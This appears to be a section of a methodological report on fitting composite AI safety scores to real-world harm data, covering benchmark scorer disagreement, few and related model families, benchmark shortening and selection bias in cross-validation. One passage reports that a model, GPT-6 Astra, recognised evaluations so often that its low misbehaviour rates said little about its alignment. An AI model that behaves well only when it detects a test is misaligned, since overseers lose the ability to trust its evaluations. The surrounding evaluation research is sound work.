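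A later, harder test is the easiest outcome to collect, because the evaluator can run it on any AI model she has access to, but different tests give different answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split five benchmarks of harmful requests into prompts and scorers, where a scorer is an AI judge plus its rules for deciding whether a reply is unsafe. They tried all 25 combinations on 13 open AI models, with every scorer judging the same replies. On the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of replies unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated about 12% unsafe. In general, changing the scorer affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), although 13 models are too few to be sure of the difference.

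A uniformly strict scorer would do little harm to a fitted score as long as the AI models stayed in the same order. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine rank positions, depending on the combination. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings also varied by type of harm, with an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. A score fitted to one benchmark's privacy results would therefore largely predict privacy as that benchmark measures it.

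Most benchmarks also ignore how often people make the requests they test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates, and that 81% cover only risks that are already well understood. They suggest multiplying the failure rate by the share of real requests in each category. The table does this for Claude 3 Haiku, an older AI model from Anthropic, using request shares from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. (The paper's own results for the last two rows appear to have the shares swapped, so they are recalculated here.)

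| Category | Test requests not refused | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

Leaving out the request shares matters if the benchmark is used as the outcome, but not if it is part of the battery. In the battery, the shares would only multiply each test's result by a constant that is the same for every AI model, and fitting can absorb that constant into the test's weight. In the outcome column, nothing corrects for the missing shares, so an average failure rate over these four categories would count self-harm and sexual content equally, although their expected numbers of failures differ by a factor of about 800.

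An AI model may also recognise a later test as a test, which would make its good behaviour there weaker evidence of alignment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the testing organisation Apollo, quoted by the news site Transformer, wrote that the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

### When each case is an AI model

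A behavioural test result describes an AI model, not a single conversation. To weight 500 tests, an evaluator therefore needs many AI models with known outcomes. OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations provide only four cases, one per model.

Four AI models can be ranked in 24 different orders. If none of the 500 tests were related to the outcome, about 21 would still rank the four models perfectly by chance, and another 21 would rank them exactly backwards. No choice of threshold could distinguish these tests from useful ones. The four models are also closely related, so they provide even less information than four unrelated models would.

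Forty AI models would be much better, but the best of 500 useless tests would still typically have a correlation of 0.49 with the outcome, as calculated earlier. To get 40 measured rates, several companies would have to count the same kinds of misbehaviour with the same grader. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that competing companies cannot share their users' private conversations. They could in principle share rates, but their policies also differ on what counts as forbidden content.

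### When each case is a conversation

If each case is a conversation, the signals have to differ between conversations. They could be the outputs of classifiers, AI judges or probes (small classifiers that read an AI model's internal activity). Behavioural test results can't be used, because they are the same for every conversation with a given AI model. A reviewer would then use the score to choose which conversations to read, rather than to judge which AI model is safer.

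Conversations are plentiful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes misalignment monitoring of all external use that involves tools. Positive cases are scarce. A common rule in medical statistics asks for ten positives per weight, which means 5,000 positives for 500 weights. The table applies this rule to the GPT-5.4 rates, treating each reply as one conversation:

| Misbehaviour | Rate per 100,000 | Positives among 700,000 conversations | Conversations needed for 5,000 positives |
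|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 4.6 | 32 | 109 million |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 111 | 31 million |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 771 | 4.5 million |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 2,256 | 1.6 million |

The rule for how many positives each weight needs is crude. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* reports that different simulation studies gave figures from 5 to 20, and that the influential early studies used a single dataset with seven variables. The rule is also meant for ordinary regression, without a penalty. *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* recommends exploring penalised methods when positives are few, but according to *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model*, a penalty cannot make up for too little data.

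Threshold gradient descent could work with fewer positives if only a few monitors matter and they score clearly higher than useless monitors do by chance. The best of 500 useless, unrelated monitors would typically have an AUC of about 0.66 with the 32 positives for extremism, and about 0.52 with the 2,256 positives for fabricated facts. A monitor with a true AUC of 0.6 would therefore be impossible to pick out for extremism but easy to pick out for fabricated facts.

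Errors in the labels make rare outcomes harder still to predict. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, and a grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. The grader is 99.99% accurate, yet two thirds of its positives are wrong, and a score fitted to them would mostly predict the grader's mistakes. Human reviewers can feasibly check the 15 flagged conversations per 100,000. If a grader also misses cases, reviewers can't find those without reading far more conversations. Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *AGORA* (2026) weights judges by their estimated reliability, but the combined verdict still has any bias that all of them share.

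Published studies combine far fewer outputs than 500. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) used the verdicts of seven AI judges to predict human ratings. They compared simple rules, such as weighted sums, with a table that has a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts. The simple rules had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table did better on artificial data in which six judges' verdicts interacted and labels were plentiful. A weighted sum therefore seems to lose little on real data, which is encouraging for composite scores.

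In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the bound on a weighted sum's estimation error grows with √(K/n), where K is the number of signals and n is the number of labelled cases used for fitting. Going from 7 signals to 500 would take about 71 times as many labels to keep the same bound. The bound doesn't assume that most signals are useless, so a sparse method might need fewer labels. But the evaluator also needs separate labels for choosing the signals and for validating the result.

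*JudgeProfile* (2026) comes closer to a large battery of signals. It fits weights for 87 attributes to reference labels, then keeps the six attributes with the largest weights. The fit uses a median of 2,131 labelled pairs per data source, or about 24 per weight. At that ratio, 500 weights would need about 12,000 pairs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines only two signals, a probe and a separate classifier, to detect misuse. The combination did better than either alone, and the full system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

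The choice of harmless cases matters as much as their number. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) trained probes on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests and set their threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. For one AI model, this blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. An evaluator who fits a score to 200 harmful conversations and 200 random harmless ones could have the same problem, because random harmless conversations rarely resemble harmful ones.

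She also has to decide whether the label describes the request or the whole exchange, because a request can sound dangerous and still get a safe reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), when classifiers trained on complete exchanges had to judge safety from the request alone, more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe.

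### Whether a weak outcome is better than none

An evaluator without access to private conversations could reply that even a weak outcome is better than choosing the weights by hand. The best candidate is probably deployment simulation with public data. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use. Within each category, they ranked the five models by each rate, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. They also used 10,000 of the conversations to rank 15 models from four companies, so an outcome column for 40 models is feasible.

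The usefulness of a score fitted to this column depends on why it predicts the WildChat rates. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.8 with the WildChat rate on new AI models, and the WildChat rate has a correlation of 0.57 with the real one. If the score is related to the real rate only through the WildChat rate, its correlation with the real rate is 0.8 × 0.57, or 0.46. But these two correlations alone allow anything in the range

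0.8 × 0.57 ± √(1 − 0.8²) · √(1 − 0.57²)

which runs from −0.04 to 0.95. The score could be excellent, or it could be useless because it has picked up peculiarities of WildChat. Those are easy to imagine: two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of nothing but a greeting.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to replace a slow outcome with a fast one, called a surrogate. By a standard definition, a surrogate is valid if a test of a treatment's effect on it is also a valid test of the effect on the real outcome. Hughes, Parast and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-Based Identification of High-dimensional Surrogate Markers*, looked for genes whose activity one day after a flu vaccination could stand in for antibody levels on day 28. They selected genes using one part of the data, combined them into a weighted sum, and tested the sum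 on the other part. In their simulations with 500 candidate signals and no valid surrogate, the false positive rate was close to the intended 5% with more than 30 participants.

They could run this check because the trial had measured antibodies in the same people. The corresponding check for AI models needs both the weak outcome and the real one, which Sheahan and Carroll had for five models. But the prediction errors for six categories of misbehaviour related to work with tools, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

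A comparison with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing AI models in invented scenarios, gives some support to weak outcomes. Across 11 AI models, the WildChat ranking correlated at 0.973 with Petri's, although Petri targets serious misbehaviour such as deception and WildChat consists of ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may measure a broad tendency towards safety. They also consider a less favourable explanation, that common failures such as invented facts and badly judged refusals dominate both rankings.

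Under either explanation, a WildChat outcome is a reasonable basis for a score that predicts common failures in chat, but a poor one for predicting rare harms or the behaviour of agents. In those cases, fitted weights would wrongly look like evidence, whereas people can at least recognise hand-picked weights as a judgement and argue about them.

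## Redundant tests, related AI models and trials of sparse selection

The second premise is that the signals and the AI models carry enough independent information. Overlapping tests and related models both reduce it, and researchers have already tried sparse selection on benchmark data that has both problems.

### How many different things a battery measures

*Effective dimensionality* estimates how many independent directions of variation a set of scores contains. Principal component analysis turns the signals into uncorrelated weighted sums. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of these sums, then

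effective dimensionality = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

The result is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variation, and p if p components share it equally. In the earlier example with three signals, two had a correlation of 0.9 and the third was unrelated to them. The components have variances of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1, so the effective dimensionality is 3² / (1.9² + 1.0² + 0.1²), or 1.95, which means the three signals count as about two.

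When all p signals have equal variance, there is a shortcut that uses only r², the average squared correlation between different signals:

effective dimensionality = p / (1 + (p − 1) · r²)

If 500 tests have an average squared correlation (r²) of 0.1, or a typical correlation of about 0.32, their effective dimensionality is 9.8. Another 500 tests of the same kind would raise it only to 9.9, because it cannot exceed 1/r², which is 10 here.

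Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated the effective dimensionality of 22 benchmarks in *BenchScope*. It was 1.7 for the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 AI models, and ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 across seven subsets of those models. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from 14 subjects), had a correlation of 0.96, so an average of the six scores counts much the same ability twice.

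Sha and Zhao also analysed single questions or tasks, which is closer to a battery of 500 tests. The table compares their results with the value expected if all the tasks were unrelated. For T tasks and N AI models, that value is roughly TN/(T + N), which is less than T because even unrelated tasks correlate somewhat by chance.

| Benchmark | Tasks × AI models | Expected if unrelated | Effective dimensionality |
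|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (practical coding) | 1,140 × 153 | 135 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 500 × 134 | 106 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 47 | 6.8 |
| LiveBench (mixed abilities) | 494 × 195 | 140 | 5.9 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 1,000 × 109 | 98 | 1.5 |

Even these numbers are too high. Sha and Zhao estimate that pass-or-fail data roughly double the effective dimensionality, and in BigCodeBench only eight or nine components stood out from those they got from shuffled data. The labels on the tests are also a poor guide to dimensionality. BFCL divides its tasks into 20 categories, but one component accounts for 81% of the variation.

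These benchmarks mostly measure ability, but safety tests don't seem to be more varied. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in eight safety benchmarks. If we treat the factors' shares of the variation as those of principal components, the effective dimensionality of the eight benchmarks is below 4.

Even when the effective dimensionality is low, a handful of tests may fail to predict harm, because effective dimensionality measures only how much the scores vary, and harm may depend on a direction in which they vary little. In the three-signal example, harm in real use could depend on the difference between the two similar benchmarks. Threshold gradient descent fits that difference last, so a score from early in the path would probably miss it. Adding more near-copies of the two benchmarks would help only by measuring the difference more precisely.

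The result also depends on which AI models are in the table. Scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 AI models, but −0.64 within a curated subset of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to larger AI models doing better on both benchmarks, which hides a trade-off among otherwise similar models. An evaluator who drops one of two tests because their scores correlate across a mixed group could lose information needed to compare the leading AI models.

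### Which near-duplicate gets the weight

Redundancy does little harm to predictions, but it makes the list of selected tests arbitrary. Suppose that tests A and B have true correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the outcome, and 0.96 with each other. In a sample of 40 AI models, B would look better than A about 30% of the time. At τ = 1, whichever looks better gets weight first, and the other may never enter the score. Selecting B instead of A would hardly affect predictions, since B alone explains 23% of the variation in the outcome and A alone 25%.

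With many such groups, the number of nearly equivalent scores becomes enormous. A battery of ten groups of 50 near-duplicates would give 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, ways to pick one test from each group. Two evaluators with different samples of AI models would almost certainly publish different lists, and both lists could predict well.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* pools public scores of 118 AI models on 114 benchmarks, selects five benchmarks, and uses them to predict scores on the others. Leaving one family of related AI models out of the data usually changed three or four of the five selected benchmarks. Predictions for the omitted family were no worse on average than in ordinary cross-validation.

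A lower threshold makes the choice among near-duplicate tests less arbitrary by letting them into the score together, but the evaluator then has to run all of them on every new AI model. She could instead average near-duplicates into one signal before fitting, or decide in advance to keep only the cheapest test in each group. The total weight on a group of similar tests is more informative than the weight on any one of them.

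### Why 40 AI models count as fewer

The rows of the table overlap as well, because many of the AI models are related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many were fine-tunes (versions trained further), merges (combinations of several models' internal weights) or quantisations (compressed copies) of a few base models. An analysis that treats them as independent will overstate its precision, and the largest families will dominate its results. Sha and Zhao's 22 benchmarks likewise cover more than 8,400 evaluations of AI models but only about 700 families.

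The effect on a correlation is easy to calculate when all families have the same size m. Let ρₓ be the correlation between relatives on a test, and ρᵧ their correlation on the outcome. If the test is useless, relatedness multiplies the variance of its chance correlation with the outcome by

1 + (m − 1) · ρₓ · ρᵧ

If the 40 AI models form eight families of five and both correlations are 0.7, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 2.96, so the 40 models provide only as much information as 13 or 14 unrelated ones. The best of 500 useless tests would then typically correlate with the outcome at roughly 0.75, instead of the 0.49 calculated earlier for unrelated models, and almost no real signal could stand out from that.

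Relatedness also undermines ordinary cross-validation. If the analyst shuffles the 40 AI models into five groups of eight, nearly every one in the held-out group has siblings among those used for fitting. A score can then predict well just by reflecting which family an AI model belongs to. For example, a test on which one company's AI models all do badly will seem to predict harm if they also happen to cause more of it.

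The split should imitate the way the evaluator will use the score:

- **For a new version of a known AI model**, a random split may be realistic, since relatives will be available in practice too.
- **For an AI model from a new family**, she should leave out one whole family at a time, both when choosing τ and the stopping point and when measuring accuracy.
- **For future AI models in general**, she should fit the score on older AI models and test it on newer ones.

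Deciding what counts as a family takes some judgement. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, who had submitted an AI model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than its architecture or type of fine-tuning did. AI models from one developer may therefore belong in the same family even if they have different base models. With only eight families, the measured accuracy will be rough, because one unusual family can change it a lot.

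Predictions are sometimes much less accurate for model families absent from the training data. With five selected benchmarks, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* predicted the remaining scores on the leaderboard HELM Lite with an R² of 0.72 under random splits and 0.38 for unseen families. For a collection of text-embedding models (AI models that turn text into lists of numbers), R² fell from 0.77 to 0.62. For subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, but this probably understates the drop, because fine-tunes whose names didn't reveal their family remained in the training data.

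### Selecting questions to predict a benchmark's total

Nobody appears to have published a trial of threshold gradient descent on AI evaluation data, so the closest evidence comes from trials of other methods for shortening benchmarks. In these trials, the cases are AI models, the signals are single questions, and the outcome is each model's score on the whole benchmark. Researchers use some "source" models to select a small share of the questions, then use those questions to predict other models' scores on the whole benchmark.

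*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 AI models per benchmark and at most 50 questions for each new AI model. The methods included the lasso, clustering, and one that uses gradient descent to choose the questions and fit the weights together. The last is the closest to threshold gradient descent, but it has no threshold rule.

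Choosing the questions carefully made little difference. The baseline was the average score on 50 random questions. Fitting ridge weights to the same questions reduced the error by 37%, and picking the best of 10,000 random sets increased the reduction only to 42%. The best previously published method achieved 30%, and the method based on gradient descent also did worse than random questions with ridge weights. When many signals overlap, almost any varied subset contains most of the information, so the weights matter more than the choice of questions.

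Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found more benefit from selection. They used far fewer source AI models (15, 30 or 50), which is close to the evaluator's situation, and kept 5%, 10% or 15% of the questions. Their preferred selection method is called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR. It starts with the question most informative about the total, and then repeatedly adds the question i with the highest value of

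I(i, total) / average of I(i, j) over the questions j already selected

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The numerator rewards questions that predict the total, and the denominator penalises near-copies of earlier choices. Threshold gradient descent has no such penalty and instead relies on the gradients of near-copies shrinking.

After selecting the questions, Bowyer and colleagues fit the weights with ridge regression or with a version that also uses products of scores on pairs of questions. On 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong questions, mRMR with the pairwise version predicted best when there were at least 30 source AI models. The lasso, one of the methods it beat, chose questions that were informative about the total but overlapped heavily with one another.

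This comparison may understate how well the lasso can perform, for two reasons. A lasso fitted to 30 AI models can keep at most 30 questions, while 10% of a 1,000-question benchmark is 100. The total also weights all the questions equally, which favours ridge over a sparse method, whereas harm in real use might depend on only a few behaviours.

**Stability.** Bowyer and colleagues also measured how consistently each method selected the same questions when they changed the source AI models, their number and the random seed. For each question, they computed the variance of a variable that is 1 if a run selects the question and 0 if it doesn't. They then compared the average variance with the value to expect from random selection:

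stability = 1 − average variance / [(n/N) · (1 − n/N)]

where n is the number of questions selected and N is the number available. Suppose that two runs each select 20 of 500 tests. By chance alone they would have 0.8 tests in common on average, which gives a stability of 0. With 10 in common the stability is 0.48, and with all 20 in common it is 1. mRMR was more stable than every other competitive method. An evaluator could calculate the same number for threshold gradient descent at each τ by refitting the score without one family at a time. She would then know how seriously to take the list of selected tests.

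With only 15 source AI models, mRMR could no longer reliably identify the informative questions. The lowest errors came from a method based on item response theory, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, then picks questions that represent the whole range. But even that method was less good at ranking the AI models. If relatedness reduces 40 AI models to the equivalent of 13 or 14, the evaluator's sample is about this small, and tests chosen to cover the battery broadly may work better for her than tests chosen for their correlation with the outcome.

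mRMR's advantage was also less clear for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. On summaries of documents, with about 20 AI models that each ran at several settings, it did not consistently beat a search through random sets of questions. Most behavioural test results are rates, so this finding may apply to them more directly.

### Stronger and unfamiliar AI models

The evaluator mainly wants to score new AI models, which tend to be more capable than those she has data on. Bowyer and colleagues tested this case by fitting on AI models from the bottom half of each benchmark's ranking and predicting the scores of the top 30%. The table shows their results with 30 source AI models and 10% of the questions. Errors are in percentage points of the total score, and the last two columns give the share of AI model pairs that each method ordered wrongly.

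| Method | Error, similar AI models | Error, stronger AI models | Wrong pairs, similar | Wrong pairs, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with pairwise ridge | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with ridge | 2.5 | 11.3 | 11% | 27% |
| Item response theory | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Clustering | 4.9 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| Plain average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |

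The method that worked best for similar AI models had three times the error of a plain average for stronger ones. A ridge fit pulls its predictions towards the average of the AI models it learned from, so it underestimates much better ones. mRMR also tends to select questions of medium difficulty for the source AI models, and a much stronger AI model may answer nearly all of these correctly. Fitting on the bottom 70% instead of the bottom half reduced mRMR's error only to 8.6 points.

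Zhang and colleagues also found that none of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average for stronger AI models. Their own method did, by starting from the average on random questions and adjusting it with predictions for the remaining questions. When Bowyer and colleagues tested this method on stronger AI models, its error was 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 for the plain average.

Neither remedy can be used to estimate harm in real use. A random sample of a benchmark's questions gives an unbiased estimate of the benchmark's total because the total is made up of all its questions. Behavioural tests are not a random sample of real conversations, so their average could be far from the rate of harm for every AI model, old or new.

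Unfamiliar model families reduced accuracy much less than stronger AI models did. Bowyer and colleagues held out five families in turn, including Qwen and Llama. The error of mRMR with pairwise ridge stayed at 1.9 points, and the share of wrong pairs rose only from 9% to 10%. Losses were larger on HELM Lite and the text-embedding models, where the task was to predict other benchmarks. This suggests that unfamiliar families matter more when the target is less closely related to the signals.

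### Selecting benchmarks to predict other benchmarks

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* studies this harder task on 11 tables of public scores. It recommends a rule called facility location, which looks for benchmarks that can stand in for the others. If A is the selected set and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, the rule tries to maximise

Σⱼ maxᵢ∈A max(rᵢⱼ, 0)

Each benchmark j thus contributes its correlation with its best substitute in the selected set. The rule adds one benchmark at a time and guarantees a final value of at least 63% of the best possible. An earlier version of the paper recommended maximising mutual information between the selected and unselected benchmarks. The current version withdraws that advice because the benchmarks that are easiest to predict from the others are not always good predictors of them.

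How much selection helped depended on the amount of data. The table compares five benchmarks chosen by facility location with five random ones:

| Table of scores | AI models × benchmarks | Cells filled | R², facility location | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | all | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
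| BenchPress | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Only the difference on the MMLU subjects is statistically clear. In BenchPress, which uses scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected, so few AI models share scores on the same benchmarks that no method did significantly better than random choice. For a rule that directly maximises explained variance, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.76 on BenchPress, but the R² on new AI models was −0.09, which is worse than predicting the average for every benchmark. On the MMLU subjects, the implied and actual values were both 0.92.

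The evaluator's table of 40 AI models and 500 tests would have fewer rows than BenchPress and ten times as many columns. She could fill every cell, but that would not help enough to make estimated correlations trustworthy. Having few AI models was also a problem on the combined leaderboards, where training on only about a tenth of them lowered R² from 0.61 to 0.14, the same as for random benchmarks.

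A high R² on newer AI models can be misleading. The paper used data from the research group Epoch AI to fit predictions on 119 AI models released before 2025 and test them on 158 later ones. Facility location had an R² of 0.64, but much of this came from the newer models scoring higher on everything. Measured against the newer models' own averages, its R² was −0.96, and no other method was above zero. An evaluator who tests a safety score on newer models should therefore check whether it distinguishes among them, not only whether it separates them from older ones.

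The paper also left whole groups of benchmarks, such as one type of text-embedding task, out of the selection process. The selected benchmarks predicted the missing group no better than random ones did. Similarly, shortening a battery without using the outcome could leave tests that represent the full battery well but miss whatever predicted harm.

### Selecting for an outcome outside the battery

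metabench, a method that Kipnis and colleagues published in 2025, shows this limit more directly. It uses item response theory to estimate the ability of each AI model, divides the range of abilities into intervals, and keeps the most informative question for each interval. A sum of smooth curves then predicts the full score from those questions. Bowyer and colleagues note that metabench needs many AI models for a good fit, and it tended to do poorly with the 15 to 50 in their trials.

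Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, compared metabench scores with rankings of AI models by how helpful or honest their replies were. The replies came from a benchmark that they had removed from the battery. Reward models, which are AI models trained to imitate ratings by people or another AI model, rated the replies. For AI models with at least 70 billion parameters, the metabench score had a correlation of only 0.20 with one reward model's helpfulness ranking. A short test can therefore predict another outcome poorly even if it reproduces a benchmark's total well.

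Gutierrez and colleagues then fitted a weight for each question to the preference ranking itself. For every pair of AI models, they applied a smooth penalty, much like the smoothed AUC, if the weighted sum ranked the less preferred model first. When fitted on smaller AI models, the weighted sum had a correlation of 0.71 with the helpfulness ranking of the large ones, compared with 0.49 for the best single task. With a second reward model, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.33 against 0.31).

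Of these trials, this one is the closest to the composite score, because its outcome is not part of the battery. That outcome is still much easier to predict than harm in real use. A reward model can easily rate thousands of AI models, and it rates their replies to test prompts, not conversations with users. The split was also by size, so a small and a large AI model from the same family could be on opposite sides of it.

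The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Gutierrez and colleagues needed around 1,000 AI models and 5,000 questions for good results. Shortening the benchmarks first reduced the number of questions to 1,500 with little loss of accuracy, but AI models with known outcomes are still needed. The researchers also found that as few as 20 AI models could be enough if an oracle chose the right ones. An evaluator has no oracle, and 20 AI models she chose for variety might not work as well.

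## Selection bias in the fitted score

The third premise is that the measured accuracy holds on new cases. A score made entirely of useless tests can look accurate on the AI models that the evaluator used to build it, and ordinary cross-validation often fails to reveal this. Selection bias inflates the measured accuracy because the evaluator used the same data to choose the signals or settings and to test the resulting score.

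### An example with 500 useless tests

Suppose none of the 500 tests is related to harm, and the 40 AI models are unrelated to each other. The evaluator correlates each test with the outcome and keeps the ten tests with the strongest correlations. She reverses the scores on tests with negative correlations, then averages the ten standardised results.

A standard formula shows how strong the chance correlations will be. It converts a correlation r across n cases into a t statistic:

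t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 40 cases, a correlation of 0.47 gives t = 3.28. For normally distributed data, a useless test gets a correlation at least this far from zero about once in 450 tries, so we should expect about one such correlation among 500 useless tests. By the same formula, the tenth strongest correlation would be about 0.37, and the ten strongest would average about 0.41.

The average of the ten tests has a much higher correlation with the outcome than any one of them:

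k·r̄ / √(k + k(k − 1)·r̄²) = (10 × 0.41) / √(10 + 90 × 0.41²) = 0.82

Here k is the number of tests and r̄ is their average correlation with the outcome, ignoring signs. The numerator is the covariance between the sum of the tests and the outcome, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that sum. The ten tests are unrelated in general, but in this sample any two have a correlation of about 0.41², or 0.17, because the evaluator picked tests that happen to correlate with the same outcome.

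The score therefore seems to explain two thirds of the variation in harm. Its expected correlation on new AI models is zero, and the correlation measured on 40 new models would usually fall between −0.31 and 0.31. The evaluator only picked ten tests and their signs, without fitting any weights. Threshold gradient descent has more freedom because it also fits weights, and at the end of its path it would fit all 40 outcomes perfectly.

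### Choosing signals before cross-validating

Cross-validating the ten-test score doesn't remove the selection bias. If the evaluator refits the score on four fifths of the AI models at a time, the correlation on the held-out fifth is still about 0.8, because the evaluator chose the ten tests using data from all the AI models, including the held-out ones.

The same mistake was common in early research on gene activity. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two datasets on which other researchers had reported almost perfect classification with two or three genes. They compared cross-validation after choosing the genes on all samples with cross-validation that chose the genes again in each training portion:

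| Data | Samples × genes | Error, genes chosen on all samples | Error, genes chosen again each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tumours and normal tissue | 62 × 2,000 | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Two types of leukaemia | 72 × 7,129 | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon, with shuffled labels | 62 × 2,000 | close to 0% | 40% to 45% |

The last row uses a different classifier from the first two, and its labels were shuffled so that they had no relation to the genes. Even so, a rule with 128 genes looked nearly perfect, and one with eight genes had an apparent error of about 10%. Calling every sample a tumour would be wrong only 35% of the time, so the corrected estimate rightly shows that the rule is useless.

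Threshold gradient descent can start from the whole battery, so analysts don't have to shorten the list of tests first. But they often do, as Ma and Huang did when they kept the 500 genes that correlated most strongly with the outcome. Any step that uses the outcome, including an informal look at which tests "seem to matter", has to be repeated within each training portion. Steps that ignore the outcome, such as merging duplicate tests, can safely come first. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* found that a fairly large number of publications still had selection bias after the problem had become well known.

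### Choosing the threshold on the test results

If an analyst tries several values of τ and reports the lowest cross-validated error, that error can be biased downward even if she selected the signals correctly. Suppose five settings are equally good, and each one's estimated error is independently as likely to be too low as too high. The probability that the lowest estimate is too low is then 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

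Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias with data much like the evaluator's. They simulated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 cases in two equal groups and 6,000 signals of pure noise. On each dataset they tuned a classifier by cross-validation and measured its true error on 20,000 new cases. The true error was 50%, but the lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for one classifier and 41.7% for another. The first classifier's lowest cross-validated error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets.

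Varma and Simon then repeated the tuning inside each training portion and used the left-out case only to measure the error. This method, nested cross-validation, gave an estimated error of 54.2% for the first classifier, which is slightly too high. They attribute the gap to fitting on 39 cases instead of 40, but an extra case can't improve a classifier on pure noise. A more likely reason is that removing one case leaves its group in the minority, 19 to 20, so the classifier tends to predict the other group for that case.

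The bias is smaller with more cases and fewer signals. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) reports results for a classifier with two tuned settings on 13 standard datasets, each with at most 60 signals. On every dataset, tuning once on all the data gave a lower estimated error than nested tuning, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. This gap is often as large as the difference between competing methods. An evaluator with 40 AI models and 500 tests should expect a bias closer to Varma and Simon's 8 to 12 points.

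Too much tuning can also make the score itself worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one shared setting for all signals to a version with a separate setting for each signal. On heart disease data, the flexible version had a lower cross-validated error but misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple one. The flexible version was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets. Variants of threshold gradient descent with several thresholds carry the same risk, since an analyst who tries 441 pairs of thresholds has many more chances to fit chance patterns in the data than one who tries 11 values of τ.

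The bias can also distort comparisons between methods. Cawley and Talbot found that three classifiers performed about equally well under nested tuning, but when they evaluated one with a common shortcut, it appeared significantly better than the other two. The shortcut tunes the classifier on only the first five training sets drawn from a dataset, then uses the median of those settings for all the dataset's training sets. A comparison between threshold gradient descent and the lasso is therefore fair only if both go through the same nested procedure.

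### Choosing what to report

The remaining bias arises outside the fitting program, when an evaluator tries several outcomes, batteries or groups of AI models and publishes the combination that worked best. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* studies a similar problem by running ten classification methods on the same gene data. It separates the bias caused by tuning each method from the bias caused by choosing the best method afterwards.

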